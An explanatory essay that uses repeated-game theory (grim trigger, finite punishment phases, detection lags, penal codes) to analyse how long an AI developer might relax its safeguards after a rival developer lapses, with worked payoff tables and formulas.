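# How long to relax AI safeguards after a rival's lapse: grim trigger versus finite punishment phases

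## Two ways to answer a rival's lapse

Companies that build the most capable AI models use safeguards to lower the risk of severe harm. These include misuse filters, monitoring, a delay before release, and security for the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

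The usual promise about safeguards depends on what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an if-then commitment. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay if they are not ready. Some promises also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its own requirements, on several conditions, when another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it doesn't say how long the adjustment would last. A safeguard-matching commitment is a promise to keep certain safeguards as long as rivals keep comparable ones. A lapse is a rival's failure to keep them, and a relaxation means lowering one's own safeguards in response.

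Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that is very good at hacking. OpenAI already has one. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it rated one of its own models Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools, that model, Astra, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build attacks on them without a person steering each step. Safeguards for such models are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A and B both accept overhead of about that size, and both hold back releases until their filters work. Then, one quarter, B ships its model with no monitoring and weak filters. B's product is cheaper to run, reaches customers earlier and turns fewer of them away. A finds out when the quarter ends.

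An unconditional commitment would require A to keep its safeguards and bear the loss. If its commitment is conditional, A has two simple replies. Under grim trigger, A drops its safeguards and never restores them. Under a finite punishment phase, A drops them for a preset number of periods, k, and then restores them automatically. If a period is one quarter and k is 4, A competes without safeguards for a year and then reinstates them, whatever it thinks of B by then. In his lecture notes *Game Theory*, Slantchev (2004) lists both among the standard strategies for repeated games and calls the finite phase Limited Retaliation.

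### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Both rules come from the study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game named for Albert Tucker's story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). When the game is applied to A and B, each developer either keeps its safeguards or lapses in each period, which gives four possible outcomes. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

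| | B keeps its safeguards | B lapses |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A lapses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the same numbers in their course slides, *Discounted Repeated Games*. The units are arbitrary, but they can be read as profit per quarter after the cost of safeguards and any accidents. The analysis depends mostly on two differences. The gain from lapsing, g, is what a developer adds to its payoff in one period by lapsing while the other complies, so g = 5 − 3 = 2. The loss from punishment, ℓ, is what it gives up in each period of mutual lapse compared with mutual compliance, so ℓ = 3 − 1 = 2.

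If A and B played only once, both would lapse. A does better by lapsing whatever B does, getting 5 rather than 3 if B complies and 1 rather than 0 if B lapses, and the same holds for B. Mutual lapse is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. Each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both complied.

Rivals can escape the prisoner's dilemma when they play it repeatedly. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation every period, and in the basic version each sees what the other did before choosing again. A strategy prescribes a move after every possible history of play. It matters that nobody knows which round will be last. Players who knew would have no reason to hold back in that round, so they would have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In comments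 on a draft of Flood's report, John Nash distinguished the hundred-round game from one of indefinite length and pointed out that grim trigger is an equilibrium in the latter.

How strongly a threat of future punishment deters a player depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next quarter counts as 2.7 today, and the same payoff a year from now counts as just under 2. Magazinnik points out in *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that δ falls with impatience and also with the chance that the game will end or its payoffs will change. A perfectly patient developer that sees a 10% chance each quarter that the race will end should still act as if δ were 0.9.

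### Threats that someone would carry out

In a repeated game, strategies can form a Nash equilibrium even if they rely on a threat that nobody would want to carry out, because the test covers only the play that the strategies actually produce. Game theorists therefore use a stricter test, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from its strategy at any point, including the middle of a punishment.

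Slantchev shows that a grim trigger can fail this test if each developer reacts only to the other's lapses. Suppose B lapses and A retaliates the next quarter. A had complied until then, so B's own strategy requires B to comply while A retaliates, for a payoff of 0. B would rather keep lapsing and get 1. Any pair of sufficiently patient players can sustain grim trigger if each reacts to any lapse, including its own, which is how Rasmusen defines the strategy in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*. The sources appear to disagree because Magazinnik, who finds grim trigger subgame-perfect only at one exact value of δ, analyses the version in which players ignore their own lapses.

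During a punishment, A and B both compete without safeguards, no matter which of them lapsed. If the punishment is finite, both restore their safeguards on the same date.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the table it is 1, because if B lapses, A can choose between 0 and 1, and B has no way to hold A below 1. Mutual lapse is therefore both what the two would do in a single meeting and the worst they can do to each other. Because each side's best reply to a lapsing rival is to lapse, the punishment needs no outside enforcer. But in this table A can make a punishment milder only by making it shorter, whereas a real developer could also drop some safeguards and keep others.

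### What the punishment consists of

"Punishment" is a slightly odd word for A's response, which is to compete without its own safeguards rather than to fine B or shut it out of the market. B then loses the advantage of being the only one without safeguards, and its payoff falls from 5 to 1. A also gets 1, which is less than the 3 it had before the lapse but more than the 0 it would get by complying alone. Relaxing safeguards therefore both protects A and hurts B, and an outsider could not easily tell which A intended.

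The two developers' combined payoff is 6 when both comply, 5 when one lapses and 2 when both lapse. So retaliation reduces the total by three times as much as the original lapse.

The count leaves out everybody else who could suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. A's relaxation adds to their risk, and they have no say in it. How much it adds depends on the safeguard. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, so if A's model is no better than B's, removing A's misuse filters adds less danger than B's lapse already did. If A's model is stronger, removing them may add much more. OpenAI distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own. The reasoning about attackers doesn't apply to the second kind. A's misalignment checks protect against A's own model, so removing them brings back all of that risk.

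By setting ℓ at 2, the table assumes that mutual lapse hurts the developers themselves. Two recent models of AI competition start from the opposite assumption. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe action earn 2 each per round, and two who both play safe earn 1. Per round, ℓ is therefore −1, and the threat of mutual lapse would not deter either player. The game becomes a dilemma only because the risk of disaster accumulates. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by the chance that disaster does not strike, so playing unsafe is worse for both once the risk of disaster passes about 13%.

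Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Equal progress raises both firms' profits until a disaster strikes, and only the risk of a disaster that ends those profits for good restrains them. When that risk is low, permanent racing is the only equilibrium outcome (under a further condition on discounting), and no threat of retaliation can support restraint. Their game is about speed and has no filters or monitoring in it, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards. If a developer expects to lose nothing when safeguards disappear, the length of the punishment makes no difference. Setting ℓ to 2 assumes that developers do lose something, through accidents, lost customers or the danger of a catastrophe that takes them down too.

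### Rules about the past and rules about the present

A rule for answering a rival's lapse can depend on history, meaning what the rival once did, or on the present state, meaning what the rival is doing now. Grim trigger and finite punishment phases are both history-dependent. Suppose B relaxes its safeguards for one quarter and restores them the next. Under a state-dependent rule, A then restores its own. Under a four-quarter punishment phase, A stays relaxed until the year is up, and under grim trigger it stays relaxed permanently, even if B keeps its promises for the next decade.

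This distinction has a technical counterpart in the Markov strategy, which Fudenberg and Koh define as one that depends on the past only through the current state. In their model, the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and the level of safety. A firm that raced last year has a more capable model today, and its rival can respond to that capability without punishing the racing itself. Firms using Markov strategies can sustain restraint if the risk is high enough. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no state carries over, so A and B face the same payoff table every quarter. Deterrence in this game requires memory, because if A ignores the past, nothing B does today affects how A will treat it tomorrow, and B may as well lapse.

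Under tit-for-tat, a player copies the other's previous move, so the punishment starts one period after the misbehaviour and lasts exactly as long. This is about as close to a state-dependent rule as the repeated game allows. A finite punishment phase instead lasts a set number of periods, and Slantchev is explicit that this number does not depend on how the lapser behaves during the phase. If B is still without safeguards on the day A reinstates, A complies alone for one quarter, receives 0, and the punishment phase starts again. Magazinnik describes a variant that avoids this, in which compliance by the lapser ends the phase early and continued defection restarts it. The variant makes A's safeguards depend partly on B's present conduct, so A needs to know that conduct throughout the punishment as well as at the moment of the lapse.

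### The question of length

Folk theorems in game theory show that, among patient players, the threat of punishment can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than its minmax payoff, so the theory does not by itself favour one rule over the other. In the simplest version of the theory, both developers see every lapse and neither makes a mistake, so a threat that works is never carried out. A then loses nothing by threatening permanent abandonment, and this threat deters rivals too impatient to be deterred by a phase of a few quarters.

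Either punishment does harm if something triggers it despite the threat, such as a rival's miscalculation, a manager cutting a corner, or a false alarm in which A punishes although B never lapsed. In a four-quarter phase, each developer then loses 2 per quarter, or 8 in total before discounting, and the public is exposed for a year. Under grim trigger, the same quarterly losses continue indefinitely. Both developers would soon want to end the punishment, since each earns 1 where it could earn 3. But if they can agree to end it, it isn't permanent, and a rival that foresees the agreement has less to fear. Magazinnik notes that cooperation is harder to sustain with a finite phase, but that players who make mistakes may prefer one.

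The choice between the rules therefore depends on the shortest and mildest punishment that still keeps a rival from lapsing, given g, ℓ and δ, and on how much each rule harms developers and bystanders when it is triggered.

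## Theory: how long the punishment must last

Suppose first that A sees every lapse at the end of the quarter in which it happens. B then gets one quarter of extra profit before A responds, and the punishment deters B if it costs B more than that extra profit. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the basic result for games that the same players repeat forever. Patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, if they all expect a single departure to return everyone to that equilibrium permanently. For A and B, the preferred outcome is mutual compliance and the one-shot equilibrium is mutual lapse, so Friedman's strategy is grim trigger.

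In the paper's introduction, Friedman argues that the usual notions of a threat make no sense in such games and offers "temptation" as the nearest equivalent. The word fits because the calculation always compares B's temptation, which is what it gains in the quarter of the lapse, with what it loses afterwards.

### Possible, but not assured

Friedman's result is one of the folk theorems, so named because game theorists knew the general idea long before anyone published it. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a stronger version for two players who discount the future. If δ is close enough to 1, every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than their minmax payoff can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

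Their proof uses a finite punishment phase. After any departure, both players hold each other to their minmax payoffs for a specified number of periods and then go back to what they were doing. Permanent punishment can be an empty threat in games where punishing badly hurts the punisher, and Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, limit the length of the phase for that reason. Earlier proofs by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein, for players who don't discount, use a similar idea, in which punishment lasts only long enough to wipe out the gain. For A and B, the permanent version is as credible as the finite one, since each one's best reply to a lapse is to lapse.

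Patient rivals will not necessarily cooperate, because permanent mutual lapse is an equilibrium at every δ. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, point out that patient players can support it just as easily as cooperation. Intermediate outcomes are also possible. Osborne (2017), in the lecture slides *Applied game theory*, gives the example of two players who alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.9, A and B could keep their safeguards only every other quarter, and neither would gain by changing its behaviour alone. The theory rules out little beyond outcomes that leave a player below its minmax payoff. For example, A won't comply forever while B lapses forever, because A would get 0 and can always get 1.

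In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission on how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) acknowledge that theory identifies the possible equilibria but doesn't predict which one an industry will reach. A safeguard-matching commitment can therefore make mutual compliance stable once two developers expect it of each other, but the commitment alone doesn't give them that expectation.

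### The condition for permanent punishment

Let A play grim trigger, and let B consider lapsing this quarter. If B complies, it gets 3 now and 3 in every later quarter. If B lapses, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later quarter, because once A has dropped its safeguards for good, B does best without its own. The lapse brings B a single gain of g = 2 and costs it ℓ = 2 in every quarter from the next one on. B counts the first of those losses at δ times its size, the second at δ² and so on, which adds up to

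ℓ(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = ℓδ/(1 − δ).

B has no reason to lapse if g is no larger than this sum. Rearranging gives the grim-trigger condition:

δ ≥ g/(g + ℓ).

In the example, the threshold is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, B's future losses are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, the same as the gain. Below 0.5, no strategy can keep both developers compliant in every quarter, unless A can do more to hurt B than drop its own safeguards. The same abrupt change occurs in Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a prisoner's dilemma, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium below 0.5 and many others appear at 0.5.

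Only the ratio of g to ℓ matters, so the condition also applies to games with different payoffs. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an AI. A player earns 30 when both cooperate, 37 by defecting alone and 17 when both defect, so g = 7, ℓ = 13 and the threshold is 0.35. Each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, which is well above the threshold, so cooperation can be sustained in theory.

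### The condition for a phase of k quarters

Now let A restore its safeguards after k quarters. B's gain is the same as before, but its losses stop when the phase ends:

g ≤ ℓ(δ + δ² + … + δ^k).

B can't do better by lapsing again every time a phase ends. It faces the same trade-off each time, so if one lapse gains it nothing, neither does a series of them. Neither developer would want to comply before a phase ends, because it would earn 0 instead of 1 for that quarter and the phase would end on the same date anyway. As with grim trigger, the strategy is subgame-perfect only if a lapse by either developer moves both of them into the phase, according to *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of Northwestern University course notes.

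The sum on the right equals δ(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). Solving for k gives the shortest phase that deters:

k ≥ ln[1 − g(1 − δ)/(ℓδ)] / ln δ, rounded up to a whole number.

If the expression in square brackets is zero or negative, no finite phase is long enough, though permanent punishment still works at exactly zero. If δ = 0.6 and g = ℓ, the bracket is 1/3 and k must be at least 2.15, so the phase must last three quarters. B loses 1.92 from two quarters of punishment, slightly less than the 2 it gained, and 2.35 from three.

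A single quarter of punishment is never enough when g = ℓ, however patient B is, because a loss of 2 next quarter always counts for less than a gain of 2 now. As a rule of thumb for any payoffs, the number of quarters must exceed g/ℓ, because the discounted sum of k terms is always less than k.

Northwestern University and Osborne both calculate thresholds for a game in which g = ℓ, so their results apply to A and B. The table below extends their figures to longer punishment phases. Quarterly discount factors are hard to picture, so the last column converts each threshold into the weight B gives a payoff one year away.

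| Length of punishment | Smallest δ at which it deters (g = ℓ) | Weight on a payoff one year away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | none | – |
| 2 quarters | 0.618 | 15% |
| 3 quarters | 0.544 | 9% |
| 4 quarters | 0.519 | 7% |
| 5 quarters | 0.509 | 7% |
| Permanent | 0.500 | 6% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the second and third quarters of punishment. Going from one quarter to two lowers the threshold for δ from 1 to 0.618, and a third quarter lowers it to 0.544. All further quarters combined, even infinitely many, lower it by only another 0.044. The only rivals that grim trigger deters and a one-year phase doesn't are those that value a dollar of profit next year at between six and seven cents today. It's hard to imagine a company that invests in AI models being that impatient, although the chance that the rivalry ends soon can lower δ a lot.

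Most of a permanent punishment is unnecessary to deter a patient rival. At δ = 0.9, permanent punishment lowers B's payoff by 18 in present value, nine times what B gained from the lapse. A two-quarter phase lowers it by 3.4 and a four-quarter phase by 6.2, both more than the gain of 2. In this model B complies under any of the three, so the further loss of about 12 from making the four-quarter phase permanent adds no deterrence.

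A doesn't know B's discount factor, but it doesn't need the exact value, because a phase that deters at one δ also deters at every higher one. A can therefore set k for the least patient rival it considers plausible. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prove that a version of the folk theorem still holds when equilibria must work for all sufficiently high discount factors at once, provided players see each other's moves.

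### When lapsing pays more

The example favours short phases because it sets the gain from lapsing equal to one quarter's loss from punishment. A developer that ships early and wins customers from everybody else may gain much more than that, as the simplest model in Ivaldi and colleagues illustrates. In that model, n firms sell an identical product at a shared high price, and a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period before a price war removes all profit. The threshold is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. The firm's gain, g, is n − 1 times its later loss per period, ℓ. The model is about prices, but the same reasoning applies wherever a lapse takes customers from several rivals at once.

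The formula for k then gives the following lengths, in quarters.

| δ | g = ℓ (two firms) | g = 2ℓ (three firms) | g = 3ℓ (four firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | never | never |
| 0.7 | 2 | 6 | never |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

"Never" means that even permanent punishment fails. With five firms and δ = 0.8, B would be exactly at the threshold, where grim trigger deters and no finite phase does. Permanence matters when a rival is close to indifferent, because even distant quarters of punishment can then affect its decision. A developer that favours a one-year phase is therefore betting either that the gain from a lapse is at most about three times the quarterly loss from punishment, or that its rivals are very patient.

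If ℓ is negative, a longer punishment phase makes lapsing more attractive. This is the case in the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where a player who plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 1.4 more in that round than under mutual safety, and then an extra 1 in each round of punishment. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs Deadlock.

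### When A finds out late

So far A has responded in the quarter after the lapse. Let L be the number of quarters in which B can lapse before A's response begins, so that L = 1 is the case above. B gains g in each of those L quarters, and the punishment only starts to hurt after them. B stays compliant if

g(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) ≤ ℓ(δ^L + δ^(L+1) + … + δ^(L+k−1)).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ shortens this to

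g(1 − δ^L) ≤ ℓδ^L(1 − δ^k).

A lag does damage on both sides of the inequality. B collects its gain more often, and it discounts the whole punishment more heavily. With g = ℓ, L = 2 and δ = 0.8, the left side is 0.36g and the right side is 0.64ℓ(1 − 0.8^k). The phase must now last four quarters, against two when A responds at once. Longer lags are much worse:

| Quarters before A responds (L) | Shortest phase at δ = 0.8 | Shortest phase at δ = 0.9 |
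|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 |
| 4 | never | 8 |

Under grim trigger the condition becomes δ^L ≥ g/(g + ℓ), so the smallest workable δ rises from 0.5 to 0.71 with L = 2 and to 0.84 with L = 4. Late detection thus moves a fairly patient rival towards the threshold, where permanent punishment does add deterrence. At δ = 0.8 and L = 3, A would need a punishment phase of three and a half years, but learning of lapses a quarter sooner would cut that to one year. Better monitoring therefore seems a far less drastic fix than relaxing safeguards for a decade or permanently.

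A third party that sees the lapse promptly makes cooperation much easier to sustain. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, analyses players who see each other's moves accurately but late. In one example with three players, everyone earns 3 if all cooperate, a lone defector earns 4, and everyone earns 1 if all defect. Player 2 sees the others at once, while players 1 and 3 see each other one period late. This delay raises the grim-trigger threshold from 0.333 to 0.414. With only two players and the same g and ℓ, the threshold would rise to 0.577. The increase is smaller with three players because player 2 starts punishing immediately, which cuts the defector's payoff to 2 before the remaining player sees the defection. As long as someone sees each player at once, the threshold in this game stays below 0.5 however long the other delays are. Between two rivals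 with no third party, it approaches 1 as the delay grows.

Kinateder also shows that the folk theorem still holds for patient players under fixed delays, and Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extend it to news that arrives after a random delay. If developers must hear of a lapse from one another, it also matters who is connected to whom. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who see only their neighbours' moves and pass messages along a network, and who may lie. A folk theorem holds exactly when the network would stay connected after the removal of any one player, so that nobody is the sole channel for news of a lapse. The players take time to establish who lapsed before they punish, and that time works like a larger L.

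### A phase is worth the same as a lottery

To a developer that cares only about its discounted payoffs, a finite punishment phase differs from permanent punishment only in size. Measured from the quarter in which punishment starts, B loses ℓ/(1 − δ) under permanent punishment and ℓ(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) under a phase of k quarters, which is a fraction 1 − δ^k of the permanent loss. If A and B instead responded to a lapse with a public draw that imposed permanent punishment with probability 1 − δ^k and no punishment otherwise, B's expected loss would be the same as under the phase. At δ = 0.9, four quarters of relaxation give B the same expected loss as a 34% chance of permanent relaxation.

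Game theorists sum this up with the continuation payoff, which Fudenberg and Maskin define in *The Dispensability of Public Randomization* as the discounted average of a player's payoffs from a given date on. With k = 4 and δ = 0.9, B's continuation payoff at the start of the punishment is 2.31 under both the phase and the lottery, compared with 3 under compliance and 1 under grim trigger. Game theorists rank punishments by this value, whatever their form. If A and B instead held a lottery each quarter with a 21% chance of ending the punishment, B's continuation payoff would also be 2.31. *Public randomization in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction* (2011) uses a public lottery to build an equilibrium in which cooperation eventually resumes after any history.

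The equivalence holds only if A has estimated B's δ correctly. Suppose A assumes B's δ is 0.9 when choosing between the four-quarter phase and the 34% lottery, but it is really 0.6. B loses 2.6 under the phase, which still deters it. Under the lottery B loses only 1.0, because most of the expected loss falls in a distant future that B hardly cares about, so B lapses. A phase imposes its loss early, so it matters to both patient and impatient rivals.

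The choice between the lottery and the phase also depends on whose losses one counts. Both impose the same expected loss on developers with a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter. Over ten years, however, the phase exposes the public to relaxed safeguards for 4 quarters, and the lottery for almost 14 on average. Anyone who cares about harm in the tenth year as much as harm in the first would much prefer the phase.

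### What the end date has to settle

The formulas treat k as a number that both developers know in advance. A real commitment would match them only if its author settled several things that "we will restore our safeguards after a year" leaves open.

The punishment phase has to be timed from when A relaxes its safeguards, because k counts quarters of actual punishment. Suppose B lapses at the start of January, A's response begins in July, and δ is 0.8. A needs four quarters of relaxation to deter B. If the clause runs for one year from the lapse, A restores its safeguards at the end of December after only two quarters, and B gains from the lapse.

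The phase then has to run its full length, because if B can end it early by restoring its safeguards and apologising, B should use the shorter period in its calculation. A also needs a rule for extra lapses, since with a detection lag it may learn during the phase that B had lapsed for a second quarter before the phase began. The formula above assumes one phase for the whole episode, so starting a new phase for each quarter would punish B more than the formula requires.

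Both developers must restore their previous safeguards on the same date. If both return with weaker filters, part of the punishment becomes permanent, which deters more but leaves the public with a loss that no formula for k includes.

Finally, the end date has to set a minimum length for the punishment as well as a maximum. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players might not carry out a punishment that hurts the punisher, as relaxation hurts A. If B expects the two to settle after one quarter, its expected loss at δ = 0.9 is 1.8, less than the 2 it gains by lapsing, so it lapses.

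## Theory: how severe the punishment must be

So far A could choose only the length of the punishment, because a developer under punishment always earns 1 per quarter in the payoff table. If A can also choose how much B loses in each quarter of punishment, then the harsher the punishment, the shorter it can be. But A must be willing to carry it out, and B must prefer accepting it to making things worse.

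Dilip Abreu worked out how harsh a punishment can be under those constraints in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988). The paper describes strategies as sets of paths, where a path lists what every player does in every future period. One path covers normal play, and the others cover what happens after somebody departs from normal play or from a punishment already under way. Abreu proved that one punishment path per player is enough, whatever the deviation and whatever happened before it. For two developers that makes three paths: mutual compliance, the punishment for a lapse by A, and the punishment for a lapse by B. If B departs from its own punishment, the same punishment starts again from the beginning.

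### Why one punishment per player is enough

Suppose A and B comply in some equilibrium with elaborate punishments. B complies because the punishment it expects after a lapse outweighs the gain. If that punishment is replaced with the equilibrium that is worst for B, B has at least as much reason to comply, and the new punishment is credible because nobody gains by departing from an equilibrium. The same replacement works inside the punishment. If B departs from its worst equilibrium, the worst credible response is to restart it. Abreu shows that discounting guarantees a worst equilibrium for each player, and calls the full set of them an optimal penal code.

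Abreu writes that with discounting there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". A clause could prescribe the same response whether a rival cut its testing short or removed every filter, and it would deter both lapses at least as well as any sliding scale. But a sliding scale does less damage if lapses happen anyway. At δ = 0.8, one quarter of relaxation deters a lapse that would bring B 0.5, while deterring a full lapse, which would bring B 2, takes two quarters.

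Abreu's result assumes that the players move simultaneously in each period. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) shows that it can fail when one player moves first and the other can reply within the same period. In the paper's first example, the second player can retaliate immediately against only one of the first player's two possible offences, and loses 2 by doing so. It will retaliate only if it is rewarded later, but the next round gives both players the same payoff, so the offender shares the reward. That payoff must be between 3 and 4 after the offence that drew retaliation, and at most 2 after the other one, so no single punishment works for both. A would face a similar problem if it could answer B's lapse within weeks, say with a rushed release that lost money.

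### The harshest threat in the prisoner's dilemma

In the table for A and B, B's minmax payoff is 1, so no credible punishment can leave B with less than 1 per quarter forever, which is worth 2.5 at δ = 0.6. Permanent compliance is worth 7.5. Grim trigger gives B exactly 2.5, its worst equilibrium payoff, so it is an optimal penal code. If it fails to deter B, no other credible punishment will.

A finite phase of mutual relaxation is always milder than grim trigger. At δ = 0.6, a phase lasting three quarters and followed by compliance is worth 3.58 to B, and one lasting five quarters is worth 2.89. A finite punishment can match grim trigger only if it includes some outcome that B likes less than mutual relaxation.

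The table contains one, in which B keeps its safeguards while A drops its own, so B gets 0 and A gets 5. Suppose that after a lapse B must do this as penance for two quarters, after which both comply. At δ = 0.6 the penance and what follows are worth 2.7 to B, close to the 2.5 of grim trigger. B narrowly prefers this to lapsing again, which would bring 1 now and then restart the penance, for a total of 2.62. A third quarter of penance would lower the value to 1.62, and B would do better by refusing forever.

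At δ = 0.8, one quarter of penance is enough to deter a lapse, because B gains 2 from lapsing and loses 3 a quarter later, a loss worth 2.4 today. One quarter of mutual relaxation never deters a lapse at these payoffs. Penance also puts one unguarded model on the market instead of two. Its practical weakness is that the developer that has just dropped its safeguards must then be the only one to keep them.

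### A short, harsh phase

A punishment can also be worse than mutual lapse for both sides at once. Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) deals with cartel members that choose how much to produce. After one cheats, they all flood the market for one period and then return to the cartel's output. Economists call this a stick-and-carrot punishment. Abreu proved that the most severe punishments that treat all firms alike take this form, and that they can be more severe than a permanent return to ordinary competition. The firms put up with the bad period because failing to punish would prolong the punishment and delay the return to the cartel's output, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain.

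For a worked example, add a third option to the table: a price war in which A and B both sell below cost and each gets −2. At δ = 0.6, one quarter of this followed by permanent compliance is worth

−2 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 2.5,

exactly as much as 1 forever. A three-month price war therefore threatens B as much as grim trigger does.

B must also prefer to stay in the price war. If it leaves and earns x that quarter, the war starts again, and B's total is x + 0.6 × 2.5, or x + 1.5. Staying is worth 2.5, so B stays only if x is at most 1. If B could earn 1.5 by raising its prices while A sold at a loss, it would leave, and the threat would not be credible.

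A price war at −2 is harsher than A needs. B has no reason to lapse if what follows is worth at most 4.17 to it, because 5 + 0.6 × 4.17 = 7.5. A single quarter at −0.33 is enough, whereas mutual relaxation takes three quarters. The price war also leaves every safeguard in place, which is a large advantage over the other punishments discussed so far.

*A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) points out that when the harshest punishment that treats all firms alike leaves them above their minmax payoffs, an asymmetric punishment can be harsher. Abreu found asymmetric punishments much harder to describe.

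### Giving the punisher a reason to punish

Relaxing safeguards is A's best reply to a lapse anyway, but a price war costs A money, so A needs a reason to start one. In a two-player example from Fudenberg and Maskin, the punisher loses 2 per period while holding the offender to its minmax payoff of 0. Threatening a punisher who shirks with a longer punishment, and whoever shirks on that one with a longer punishment again, eventually fails at any fixed discount factor. Each step requires more patience than the one before, and a very long punishment is not much more severe than a long one.

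Their solution for two players is a finite minmax phase that restarts if either player departs from it. The phase must be long enough to cancel the gain from the original departure, but short enough that a player in the middle of it, counting the return to cooperation, expects more than its minmax payoff and so has no reason to abandon the phase.

With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to minmax one another at once, so Fudenberg and Maskin add a reward for punishing. If B departs, A and C minmax B long enough to wipe out its gain. All three then cooperate again, on terms slightly better for A and C than if either had failed to punish B. This bonus gives A and C a reason to carry out the punishment even when it lowers their own payoffs.

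The bonus requires that players' payoffs can move separately. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players always receive the same payoff. Any two of them can hold the third to 0, but no equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, because nobody can punish one player without punishing all three. Developers who cared only about avoiding a shared catastrophe would be close to this position. Competition for customers separates their payoffs, because A and C can take customers from B and keep them.

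The best-known objection to grim trigger, which also applies to a finite phase of mutual relaxation, is that both developers would want to call off the punishment once it started. Farrell and Maskin argue that players who believe cooperation is sustainable will not give it up just because one of them once cheated. Their solution for the prisoner's dilemma is penance, in which the cheater, B, complies alone for a while. A earns 5 during that time, so it would not agree to stop early. They prove that such punishments can support any outcome above the minmax payoffs if the players are patient enough. *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993) sets a less demanding test, under which a player can credibly object to a harsh punishment only if some other self-enforcing agreement never treats anyone that badly. Grim trigger fails even this test whenever a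 finite phase would also deter, because the finite phase never leaves anyone as badly off.

### What B loses when A relaxes

The table sets B's loss from punishment, ℓ, at 2 per quarter. For a real developer, the loss would come mainly from the end of its market lead, because A's product would now be as cheap as its own and released as early, and from a greater risk of disaster, because a second company would be running without safeguards.

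The market lead probably matters more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the stakes of all three, so each lab bears only part of the danger it adds. When the labs put half their computing power into capability research, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Labs that were merely impatient and ignored each other's losses would refuse that month only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.75 points, so competition for the prize has to explain the difference. Gan chose the strength of the competition to reproduce that research share, so the result shows how strong it would have to be and doesn't measure how strong it is.

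Theorists disagree about how much a shared risk restrains competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe harms winner and loser alike, so players race however severe it would be. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to lower the risk by stopping, and find that when the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused.

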